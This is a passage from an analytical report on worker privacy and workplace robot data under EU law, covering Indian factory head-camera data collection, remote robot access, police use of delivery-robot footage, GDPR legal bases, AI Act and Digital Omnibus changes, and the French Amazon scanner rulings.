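The Roomba is a household robot, so the leak is only an analogy for a workplace. But a maker of workplace robots could easily send pictures along the same chain, from robot to manufacturer to labelling company to contractor. At each step, more people whom the employer has never met can see the pictures. Blacking out people, as idealworks describes, would remove much of this risk if it happened before any contractor opened the images.

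### Head cameras in Indian factories

Robot developers also want recordings of skilled human hands, and in 2026 this demand led to Indian factory workers wearing cameras on their heads. The industry calls this first-person video egocentric data. The evidence from these factories applies to robot cameras only by analogy, because people wore the cameras, but it is the most detailed available on how one recording can be used both to train robots and to monitor staff.

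DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers are involved. Two teenagers founded one of the collectors, Egolab.AI, in January 2026, and the American company Build AI bought it in March. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that Egolab packages footage for robot makers, which Egolab claims include Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI. Another collector, Objectways, sells such data from the southern city of Karur. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) also names Humyn Labs and Scale AI.

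Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend between $1.5 billion and $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of this footage over the next two to three years. If the low figures belong together and the high figures do too, that is $15 to $50 per hour. The spending range is too wide to indicate much about the market's eventual size, but even $15 per hour is far more than the people in the recordings receive.

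*AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026; first published by openDemocracy) draws on interviews with 20 workers at two unrelated garment factories near Delhi, Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global. Workers there received a carton of mango drink for taking part in the data collection. One tailor at Pearl Global had been earning about £115 a month. A Guardian investigation similarly found that factories were paid for taking part while workers got nothing extra, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*. eWeek's account of the same investigation adds that factory owners worried about their margins and resisted attempts to pay workers directly.

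People who film themselves working in homes and markets do get paid. Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes a housewife who earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for an hour of video of herself doing chores such as slicing mangoes. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports that the San Francisco staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear head cameras while they serve customers. One likely reason for the difference from factory workers is that a vendor or a housewife can easily say no.

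Egolab tells factories that workers take part voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had obtained their consent, verbally or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had taken consent "in our own way", and did not elaborate. At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff told workers that the cameras would show clients the quality of their sewing and bring in more orders. A manager there said that senior management had not told staff the purpose, so they had described it as training for future workers.

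Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur for $90 a month, was wearing a GoPro for the third time when a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) told her what it was for. Indian law offers her little help so far because most of the privacy provisions in the 2023 data protection act, particularly those on consent, take effect only in mid-2027. The IT ministry is already investigating Human Archive, a start-up that puts camera headsets on gig workers, over consent and privacy, according to OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

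Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, argues that egocentric data are not personal data, because nobody can match a hand in the dataset to the person the trained model harms. She wants workers to have collective rights over the data instead. Her case for collective rights is good, but her claim that the data are not personal is doubtful for the original recordings. According to Scroll, the people who handed out the cameras at Pearl Global wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's staff ID. Anyone with that list could match a recording to a worker.

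Egolab also says that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Workers at Pearl Apparel prised open the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and heard everything they had said. Both accounts can be true, because the cards held the original recordings and Egolab's claim covers only the processed copy.

#### From training data to performance reports

In return for access to the workforce, Egolab offered factories free "efficiency reports" made from the same footage. Scroll saw a sample, which gave productivity figures for the "best worker" and the "worst worker" based on how much of the eight hours each had spent working. It put the average time not worked at 2.2 hours per day and the lost output at about 33,000 rupees per day. It also recorded that people from other stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m.

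The sample's figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. It put talking with co-workers at 32% of idle time in one place and "socializing" at 51% in another, and it is unclear how the two figures fit together. A tailor who asks a colleague about a seam might also count as idle. The 75-second gap at the shelf raised the same problem, but here software has supplied a reason for the gap, and a manager may believe it too readily.

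A sample report shows what Egolab was offering, and some evidence suggests that an employer wanted it. A mid-level manager at Pearl Apparel told openDemocracy that senior management would phone to ask why workers were not wearing the cameras for the whole shift, because otherwise "no productivity analysis can happen". Neither openDemocracy nor Scroll describes a finished report on workers at the two factories, or says that an employer disciplined anyone because of the footage. The companies did not respond to openDemocracy's questions.

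The workers took the cameras off and put them back on to make the footage useless, switched them off, or left them off after going to the toilet. Some complained that the devices grew hot and gave them headaches, and one told Scroll that it was impossible to talk to a spouse while wearing a microphone. The manager at Pearl Apparel said that no worker wore the camera for all eight hours. The recording stopped at both factories after two weeks.

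It is unclear how much the resistance contributed to that. Strikes over pay were spreading through the area at the time, and workers at Pearl Global stopped work twice, so management had other reasons to avoid a conflict. But the tactic depended on workers wearing the cameras on their heads. Someone who works next to a robot cannot take its camera off and put it on the bench, and covering the lens may disable a safety function. Any power workers have to refuse recording by a robot must therefore come from an agreement or from the machine's settings.

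### Remote operators and support staff

Manufacturers disclose some remote access to workplace robots. A Nilfisk floor cleaner may send pictures to Brain Corp when it gets stuck, and Boston Dynamics' technicians can open Stretch's encrypted logs. Teleoperation requires more access, because the operator needs a live view throughout. These arrangements show that outsiders can see into the workplace, but they are not evidence that anyone has misused that access.

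The nearest well-documented comparison is Amazon's warehouse video, which does not involve robot footage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed people who review these videos, including a man in Bengaluru. Reviewers spend at least eight hours a day at the screen and get through up to 8,000 videos, which would allow 3.6 seconds per video in an eight-hour day. Some earn as little as £212 a month. Their work helps fine-tune the system Amazon uses to monitor its warehouse staff, and their own employer ranks their output against that of their colleagues.

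Staff at a robot's remote support desk may likewise be poorly paid and have to look at images of strangers very quickly. A reviewer with 3.6 seconds has little time to wonder who is in the picture, which offers some privacy but is a weak safeguard. The contractors in the Roomba case needed only to notice a few striking images and have a way to copy them. An employer can ask the support company whether its staff can take screenshots, and whether it records who opened which session.

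The robot's log also contains data about its remote operators, who are workers too. A teleoperated humanoid receives commands from one person at a time, so the timestamps of those commands would show how fast that person reacted and how long they paused. If the operator's login is attached, the timestamps measure that worker's performance as directly as a pick rate does. An agreement that protects only the people in front of the camera would not cover the operator.

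### Police, litigants and intruders

The best-documented disclosure to the police followed an attempt by two men in Los Angeles in 2023 to steal a Serve Robotics robot that delivered food for Uber Eats. 404 Media's *Serve food delivery robots are feeding camera footage to the LAPD* reported, based on internal emails, that the company had given the city's police department video filmed by the robot. According to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*, Serve shared footage both voluntarily and after a subpoena, and the court convicted both men. Serve had met the police beforehand to "open a line of communication".

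The police department said that robot delivery companies provided footage only when they had been the victim of a crime, according to a statement quoted in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (Quintana, 2023). It also told 404 Media that it knew of no other case in which it had needed a robot's footage, according to Jalopnik's *Food Delivery Robots Record Camera Footage To Send To The LAPD*. Serve said it "routinely" deletes its camera feeds, with exceptions, according to Government Technology's *Do food delivery robots share footage with law enforcement?*.

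This commercial robot filmed men on a public street who were strangers to the company. In a warehouse, the police department's limit would protect workers less than it seems to, because an employer who suspects an employee of stealing stock is the alleged victim and could hand over robot footage on the terms the department described. Civil lawsuits also allow subpoenas, so an injured worker might obtain a recording that helps their claim, and an employer's insurer might obtain one that hurts it. The Serve case was criminal, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

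Outsiders may also get data from a robot without asking for it. *Cybersecurity AI*, a paper on Unitree's G1 humanoid, reports that the robot sends telemetry to outside servers without notifying the operator. The paper also describes a flaw in how the robot connects to Wi-Fi. Because all units share the same built-in encryption keys, someone within Bluetooth range could exploit the flaw to take full control of the robot's computer, then try to reach its cameras and microphones.

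The researchers demonstrated these weaknesses on a robot they were examining and did not document a break-in at a workplace. But an employer who had asked only its supervisors and suppliers who received the data might not have learned about the reports to the servers or the flaw. Finding them required capturing the robot's network traffic and reverse-engineering its software.

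## Testing each use under EU data protection law

Each use of a robot's data must comply with the GDPR separately; the law does not approve or ban the robot as a whole. As an example for the whole test, suppose each of the 20 picking-assist robots in the hypothetical warehouse has a front camera, and the employer wants to keep all the video for 30 days in case of an accident.

### Who is the controller?

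The employer decided to store the video and for what purpose, so it is the controller. A manufacturer that only hosts the files is a processor, and its contract must bind it to the employer's instructions. If the manufacturer also uses the files for its own purposes, calling it a processor in the contract does not settle its role. According to CMS, the two companies may sometimes be joint controllers if they pursue a purpose together. Article 26 then requires them to agree who informs the workers and who answers their requests.

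The GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply if support staff outside the EU can view the robot's camera feed, even if no file is saved.

### Why workers' consent rarely counts

Every use needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent, which looks like the most respectful basis, must be freely given, and according to the GDPR's recitals this is unlikely when one side has much more power than the other. A picker who needs the job may well sign a consent form because refusing seems risky.

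Consent is also impractical here because workers can withdraw it at any time. If one of the 40 people on a shift did so, the employer would have to stop filming that person while the robots kept driving through the same aisles.

Consent can work for something separate and optional. An employee might volunteer to demonstrate a task to a humanoid robot for extra pay, while colleagues who decline keep the same work and prospects. Indian law governs the head-camera projects in Indian garment factories, but they would have failed the EU standard for consent because some workers did not know what the recordings were for.

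The employment contract is another possible basis, but only for data the employer needs in order to perform it. Paying wages requires a record of hours, but not video of someone loading a robot.

### Why a safety duty does not license recording

Article 6 allows processing that a legal obligation requires, but an employer generally cannot rely on its duty to keep people safe as the legal basis for recording them. CMS explains that the obligation must specify the processing itself, and safety law generally does not. It requires the manufacturer or employer to manage the risk and lets them choose between a barrier and sensors, so the duty can be met without recording a month of video.

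Some laws require particular records. CMS mentions reporting and documentation duties under product safety law and, in future, logs from high-risk AI systems. An employer can rely on such a law for the records it requires, but not for anything else the robot saved.

Article 6 also allows the processing of personal data to protect someone's vital interests. If a robot finds a person lying unresponsive on the floor and sends an image and a location to the emergency services, this basis can justify the transmission but not the continuous filming that came before it.

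The safety duty still helps the employer, because it carries considerable weight when someone balances the employer's interests against the workers'.

### How legitimate interest is weighed

A private employer usually has to rely on the legitimate interests test in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The employer must have a genuine and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the workers' interests and rights must not override it.

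The employer has a very strong case for live sensing. Detection directly benefits the people in front of the camera, because they are the ones the robot could injure. A robot in shared aisles also needs its sensors to operate.

Running operations, such as planning the robots' trips, is also a legitimate interest. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that even a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' data to sponsors. But this interest weighs less than preventing injuries, because the employer gets most of the gain from faster picking while staff lose privacy.

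Workers cannot avoid the robot without neglecting their work, and they depend on the organisation that holds its records. CMS argues that the outcome depends on the technology, and that processing data on the device, removing identities before storage, keeping data only briefly and clearly limiting its purpose all strengthen the employer's case. Whether the same interest in safety justifies the processing can therefore depend on the robot's design.

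If the robot recognises faces to log people in, it uses biometric data to identify them, so Article 9's stricter conditions also apply. CMS notes that merely detecting a person so the robot can brake generally falls outside that article.

### National employment rules and works agreements

Article 88 lets EU countries, and the parties to collective agreements, adopt more specific rules for employee data. CMS names one such rule, section 26 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, as the legal basis for robots that work with staff in Germany, but section 26 is a less secure basis than this suggests.

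Case C-34/21, which the EU Court decided in March 2023, concerned livestreamed lessons arranged by the education ministry of the German state of Hesse during the pandemic. The ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent but not teachers. For teachers, it relied on a state rule allowing data processing necessary for employment, and their staff council objected. The Court held that a national rule under Article 88 must do more than repeat the GDPR. It must contain specific safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. National courts must disregard a rule that lacks these safeguards unless it meets the GDPR's separate conditions for a legal basis in national law.

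The main clause of section 26 has nearly the same wording as the Hessian rule, so a German employer would be unwise to rely on section 26 alone for a robot project and should check that the use also complies with Article 6 directly. In practice, the questions about necessity are much the same under both provisions.

A works agreement, a binding contract between an employer and the body that represents its employees, can also be a legal basis. Case C-65/23, decided in December 2024, concerned a German company that had moved employee data to Workday, a group-wide cloud system, while testing it. A works agreement allowed the company to transfer listed items such as names, start dates and business contact details. It also transferred unlisted data, including salary details, private addresses and tax numbers, and an employee sued.

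The Court held that a works agreement must comply with the whole GDPR, including its rules on necessity, and that judges may fully review whether it does, even if the negotiating parties agreed that the processing was necessary. Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200 for his loss of control over the data, which is a weak deterrent by itself.

By analogy, the employer in the warehouse could not make its 30-day archive lawful by getting the works council to agree to it. In Germany, the employer separately needs the works council's agreement to introduce the robots.

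### Necessity and the dashcam ruling

The archive is hard to justify as necessary. Suppose 20 robots each film for 7.5 hours a day. In a month with 22 working days, they produce 3,300 hours of video. If there are ten collisions or emergency stops in that month, and one minute of video is enough to understand each, the employer needs ten minutes of it. These numbers are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

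A ring buffer is a less intrusive way to get those ten minutes. It is short-term storage that continually overwrites itself, and the system saves the buffer's contents only when a defined event occurs.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this idea in May 2018, in case VI ZR 233/17. Two cars had collided in Magdeburg while turning left in adjacent lanes, and each driver said the other had strayed out of their lane. One driver's dashcam had been recording the whole journey. The lower courts refused to look at the video.

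The Federal Court held that recording everything on the road without a specific reason broke data protection law. Such recording was not necessary to preserve evidence, because a camera could overwrite its footage at short intervals and keep it only after a collision or hard braking. CMS applies this to robots and concludes that a robot may use its cameras to navigate but may not keep everything they capture.

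This analogy has weak points. The case concerned a public road, and the court applied the German law in force just before the GDPR. The relationship between strangers in traffic also differs from that between an employer and its staff. Still, the technical argument applies well to the workplace, and an employer's power over its workers makes continuous storage harder to justify, if anything.

The court also allowed the driver to use the video as evidence, even though he had recorded it unlawfully, because his interest in proving his case outweighed the other driver's interest in privacy. Workers therefore cannot rely on a court to ignore unlawfully recorded footage, and they are safer if the video is never stored.

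A ring buffer can miss incidents, since a worker may report a bruise the next day or a near miss may happen without hard braking. Those gaps could justify a button for saving the last minute by hand, or perhaps somewhat longer retention at one dangerous crossing, but they hardly justify keeping footage of every aisle for a month.

De Lombaert, Rijal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mass Collection of Workers’ Data in Warehouse Facilities* that protecting workers does not require a blanket reduction in data collection, and that warehouse systems can support well-being if they collect the right amount and types of data. Someone studying awkward lifting, for example, may need more detailed posture data for a week. That is a reason to run a limited study with its own purpose, not to keep a general archive in case it becomes useful.

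### Notice to workers and the Strasbourg rulings

Articles 13 and 14 require the employer to tell people who is processing their data, for what purpose, on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long the employer keeps the data and what rights they have. CMS suggests doing this in layers, with pictograms and a recording light on the robot, notices on site and a QR code leading to the full text. This is sensible for visitors and cleaners, but regular staff learn little from a camera symbol because they most need to know whether anyone will use the data to assess them.

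The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has dealt with this problem in two cases. It rules on whether states have protected the right to private life, so its judgments affect private employers through national courts. Neither case involved a robot, so both apply here only by analogy.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a sales engineer had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

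The Strasbourg court found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life. An employer's instructions, it wrote, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It told national courts to examine:

- whether the employer announced the monitoring, and its nature, before it began
- how far the monitoring went, and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, with weightier ones needed to read the content of messages
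- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- whether there were adequate safeguards

Bărbulescu knew his employer's rule against private use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance that his employer would monitor him, or how closely. Warehouse workers may be in a similar position. They can see that the robot has a camera, and they know they are supposed to work steadily, but they cannot infer from either fact that software measures the seconds between the robot's arrival and their confirmation.

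*López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) had the opposite outcome. A supermarket manager found that stock worth between about €8,000 and €25,000 was missing each month. He told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the entrances and exits, but not about the hidden ones facing the tills. After ten days the recordings showed employees stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people. Five of them took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

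The court found no violation of their right to private life, by fourteen votes to three. The manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, and the losses were large. The hidden cameras covered only the tills, which were open to the public, and ran for a short period. Few people viewed the recordings, and the company used them only to trace the thefts. The judges warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify covert filming.

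This case gives employers less freedom to film secretly than they sometimes assume. A robot fleet that records every aisle all year has almost none of the features that counted in the supermarket's favour. Searching its ordinary footage for a suspected thief would resemble the Spanish case only if the suspicion were concrete, the losses serious and the search narrow. Even then, the employer could have breached the duty to give notice under data protection law, which the Strasbourg court treated as a separate matter with its own remedies.

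The court also said that people can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, and less in places that colleagues or the public can see. An aisle is one of the less private places, but a robot may move between the two kinds of place within a minute, so the notice should describe where the robots drive and which places they have to avoid.

### When the purpose changes

Suppose the employer now keeps only short clips of collisions and has told everyone so. A year later, a manager wants to use the clips for something else. Article 6(4) requires the employer to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless the workers consent or a law provides for the new use. The check covers the link between the purposes, the context in which the data were collected, including the relationship between the employer and the workers, how sensitive the data are, how the new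 use could affect people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

Using the clips to redesign a dangerous crossing passes easily, because the new purpose is still safety, the workers would expect it, and nobody needs to identify the people filmed. Using the clips to see who walks slowly does not pass, because the link to safety is weak and someone could lose a bonus or a job as a result.

Most real proposals fall between these, and the most likely is using the data to train software. CMS treats this as a change of purpose, which needs either its own legal basis or a check finding it compatible with the original purpose. It recommends requiring formal approval of that check before any training begins.

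### Impact assessments and automated decisions

An impact assessment is the written risk analysis that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. CMS says it is mandatory for extensive, systematic surveillance of places open to the public, and generally advisable for new technology. This slightly understates the requirement for robots that work among employees. The EU's data protection authorities have adopted guidelines that list nine signs of high risk, two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring, new technology, the combining of datasets, and the processing of vulnerable people's data. Employees count as vulnerable because of the imbalance of power between them and their employer. A fleet of camera robots linked to scanner logins could easily meet all four.

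The employer should therefore assume that it needs an assessment, and do it before buying, while it can still choose a robot without microphones. Under Article 35, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives where appropriate. If the risk is still high after all the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a robot brakes for a person or sends a picker to one shelf instead of another, the effect is normally too small for the article to apply. An automatic warning, a lost bonus or a worse shift can be significant enough. The employer may automate decisions covered by the article only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the worker's explicit consent, and the worker must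 generally be able to demand that a human reconsider them.

A decision can still count as automated when a manager signs whatever the software proposes. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a pace score could fall under Article 22 if supervisors nearly always follow it. The employer should be able to show cases in which a supervisor looked at the circumstances and did not follow the score.

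### The AI Act and the Data Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties but does not replace the GDPR test. Its clearest limit for workplaces is a ban on AI that infers people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. A humanoid robot is not allowed to analyse a colleague's face or voice to judge whether they are bored or frustrated. The European Commission's guidelines classify tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion, so a system that detects fatigue near dangerous machinery may be allowed. General monitoring of stress at work does not count as a safety reason under the guidelines.

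The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. This may well cover software that turns robot logs into performance ratings. It probably does not cover software that sends the nearest free picker to the next shelf, as long as the software ignores how each person behaves. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

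Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is mostly obvious with a low platform on wheels, but less so with a talking humanoid whose voice may belong to a remote operator. CMS suggests using the same labels and lights for this notice and the one the GDPR requires. That would be convenient, but someone who is told only that a machine uses AI still doesn't know who will see the recording.

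The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data the product generates. An employer can use this right to get fleet data out of a manufacturer's cloud, which helps employers who do not want to depend on one supplier. The manufacturer needs a contract with the employer before it may use even the non-personal data.

The EU Data Act does not permit employers to use data about their staff. The GDPR prevails if the two laws conflict, and CMS points out that an employer who requests camera recordings showing identifiable workers needs a separate legal basis to receive them. Owning the robot may give an employer a fair argument for getting its data from the manufacturer, but it does not justify using data about workers.

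### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI is now law, but the part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Main relevance to robots |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies, with no changes from the Omnibus yet | Every use of workers' personal data |
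| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Cameras and microphones that judge mood |
| AI Act: Article 50 notice | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Robots that talk or otherwise interact with people |
| AI Act: high-risk employment systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Software that evaluates workers |
| AI safety functions in machinery | New requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Detecting people and braking |
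| Data Act | Applies since 12 September 2025 | Access to data held by the manufacturer |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets the new dates for high-risk systems. The law firm COBALT stresses that the delay does not apply to the transparency duties in Article 50.

The amendment also treats a robot's safety functions differently from software that evaluates workers. It moves machinery into a part of the AI Act where most of the Act no longer applies directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules instead. This change covers only systems classed as high-risk because of product safety. Software that evaluates workers is high-risk because of its use in employment, so its supplier would still have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties even if the data came from a machine.

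A transitional rule may matter more in practice, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one unit sold before then is enough to cover later units of the same model, so a company could go on selling an old rating tool for years. But fleet software is updated constantly, and it isn't clear how many small updates add up to a significant change. Buyers can avoid this uncertainty by requiring compliance in the contract.

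The amended AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few provisions such as one on correcting bias. An employer that introduces pace ratings in 2026 therefore cannot wait until 2027 to check whether they are lawful under the GDPR.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament was expected to settle its position in February, and that the final negotiations can start only after that. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR. The Council rejected that change, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it added standards for pseudonymisation instead.

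This is good news for workers whose logs carry a number instead of a name, but the position on AI training is less reassuring. According to Rudl, companies could train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, even without pseudonymising the data, while people would keep a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group, goes further and argues that the text would presume that the company's interest prevails for almost anything done "in the context of AI". noyb is campaigning against the proposal and describes it harshly, but it correctly notes that the right to object already exists, so keeping it adds no new protection. If the clause became law as noyb reads it, a robot maker could much more easily defend reusing recordings from its customers' warehouses.

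Two other changes would affect workers directly. The Commission proposed to make automated decisions under Article 22 easier, but a Council draft from March appears to have dropped this, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse requests for access to personal data if they consider the requests abusive. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights, and a picker who wants to know what a robot's log contains would also have to start with an access request.

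### Collision avoidance

Live collision avoidance passes the test if the robot processes images in its working memory and discards them at once. The employer is the controller, and its interest in preventing injuries is about as strong as a legitimate interest can be. Workers may object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation, but the employer would normally have compelling reasons to continue, because it can't let a robot drive without detecting the person who objected. The notice can be short, and Article 22 doesn't cover decisions like braking.

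Storing data needs its own justification. By analogy with the dashcam ruling, an employer can defend saving a minute before and after a collision. Running a full sensor log all day "for safety" is not defensible unless an engineer is looking for a particular fault and switches the log off afterwards. An employer that may want to use a clip against a careless worker should decide this in advance and say so in the notice, because that possible use changes how staff will regard the camera.

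### Fleet-wide model training

If the manufacturer wants to use images from all its customers' robots to improve its navigation software, it needs its own legal basis as a controller for that purpose. The employer also needs a legal basis for handing over the images, and its interest in saving money on the next software update is fairly weak.

CMS cites a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training, subject to a three-stage assessment and robust safeguards. It also found that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone can extract personal data from the model, the GDPR applies to it. Respecting a worker's objection is then technically difficult, which is a good reason to deal with objections before training begins.

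The decisive issue is whether the manufacturer needs recognisable employees in its recordings. It doesn't need them to learn the layout of shelves, and it can remove people from the images before they leave the site. It does need pictures of people to learn how to avoid them, but those people could be paid volunteers in a test hall. The manufacturer may reasonably reply that volunteers don't behave like tired pickers at the end of a shift. That could justify using a small, carefully selected set of real recordings with faces and voices removed, but not a continuous upload from every robot.

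It is less clear whether task logs are personal data once they reach the manufacturer. In September 2025 the EU Court held, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. A manufacturer that receives arrival times and worker numbers but no rosters might rely on this ruling, but not if its support staff can open the login records. The data remain personal for the employer, which must still tell its staff who receives them.

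### Individual pace reports

Of the three uses, pace reports rely on the data that looks least sensitive, but they are the hardest to justify. The employer is the controller, and it has a legitimate interest in knowing whether people do their work. But the order system already shows how many items each person picks each day. A report built from robot logs adds the time between picks, and the employer would have to explain why it needs that.

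Average waiting times per zone are enough to place staff where robots are waiting. To help a new employee who is struggling, a supervisor can look at that person's totals and talk to them. A standing minute-by-minute report on everyone's pace would probably fail the necessity test because these alternatives are less intrusive. National regulators' decisions on comparable data from warehouse scanners are the nearest guide available.

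The other steps make the report even harder to defend. If the employer introduced the logs to route robots, ranking workers is a new purpose that is only weakly linked to the old one and could have serious consequences. The employer will almost certainly need to carry out an impact assessment. If the report triggers warnings automatically, or supervisors follow it without thinking, Article 22 also applies, and from December 2027 the software may count as high-risk under the AI Act.

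A narrower report could be lawful. It might cover daily totals over several weeks, leave out short gaps, correct for robots that arrived late, and let workers see their own figures before anyone discusses them. If an employer finds such a report useless, it should re-examine why it wanted minute-by-minute data.

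## Applying the warehouse monitoring rulings to robot logs

No regulator or court appears to have published a decision on worker data from a warehouse robot, so the existing rulings apply to robots only by analogy. The rulings closest to a robot's task log concern the handheld scanners that Amazon's warehouse workers use, which are much like the ones in the hypothetical warehouse, but these rulings conflict with each other. Other decisions deal with fixed cameras and managers' notes.

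### Amazon's scanners in France

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record tasks such as storing, picking and packing as they happen. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon used this data to track 43 quality indicators. A supervisor could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, the working time and any interruptions. The scanners could fully track only what Amazon calls direct tasks, not indirect ones such as moving bins to a picking area or training a new colleague.

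The CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected the offices of Amazon France Logistique and two of its warehouses in November 2019, after press reports. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million, about 3% of its annual revenue according to SecurityWeek. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business constraints and high targets could justify using scanners, but objected to three figures that Amazon computed from the scans (*Employee monitoring*, CNIL, 2024).

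An indicator called "stow machine gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item for storage less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more. According to the CNIL, "latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes.

The CNIL decided that Amazon's legitimate interest could not justify any of the three indicators. The two measures of inactivity meant that workers might have to explain any pause, however short, and the fast-scan indicator monitored every act of storing to the second. Supervisors already had many other real-time figures for protecting quality and safety. The CNIL also objected to the scale of the system, which covered everything that several thousand people did with a scanner.

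Amazon defended the indicators as a way to support employees and said live data let it move trained staff between teams when orders peaked. It still chose to switch off the fast-scan indicator and raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Amazon also appealed the ruling.

### Why the Council of State accepted the indicators

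On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million (judgment no. 492830, on Légifrance, the official French legal database). According to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, the main finding was that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions.

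PPC Land, a news site that covers data protection, reports that the court gave a separate reason for each indicator. It accepted the fast-scan indicator because two scans in quick succession may mean an item is in the wrong place, and Amazon wants to find and correct these errors. The court did not think this pressured workers to work at a particular speed. If anything, the indicator discourages haste, so the ruling on it is a poor precedent for software that flags slow workers. The indicator also applied to only one of the four direct tasks.

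The idle-time indicator was allowed because it flagged only periods of more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan, not shorter pauses, even frequent ones. It covered only people assigned to direct tasks and did not apply to their statutory breaks.

The CNIL and the Council of State described the latency indicator differently, and the difference probably mattered. The CNIL said it could detect any interruption of one to ten minutes during a direct task. The Council of State treated it as a check on scanner activity immediately before and after scheduled breaks, and found that monitoring such a narrow window was not too intrusive. An employer therefore cannot cite the judgment as permission to measure every short pause throughout a shift.

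### Why 31 days was too long

Amazon kept all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days, for both permanent and temporary workers. It said it needed them to reassign, advise and support staff, plan work and assess performance. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to prove that it complies with data minimisation. Amazon lost on storage because it did not show why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days.

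A single retention period for all data is hard to defend because different purposes need different data. A supervisor moving people to packing needs to know where the backlog is at that moment, and a record of someone's pauses three weeks earlier doesn't help. Appraisals require older data but can use totals. The CNIL, for example, had suggested real-time data plus a selection of weekly totals. The Council of State did not set a maximum number of days, so deleting everything after 30 days would not by itself make a system lawful.

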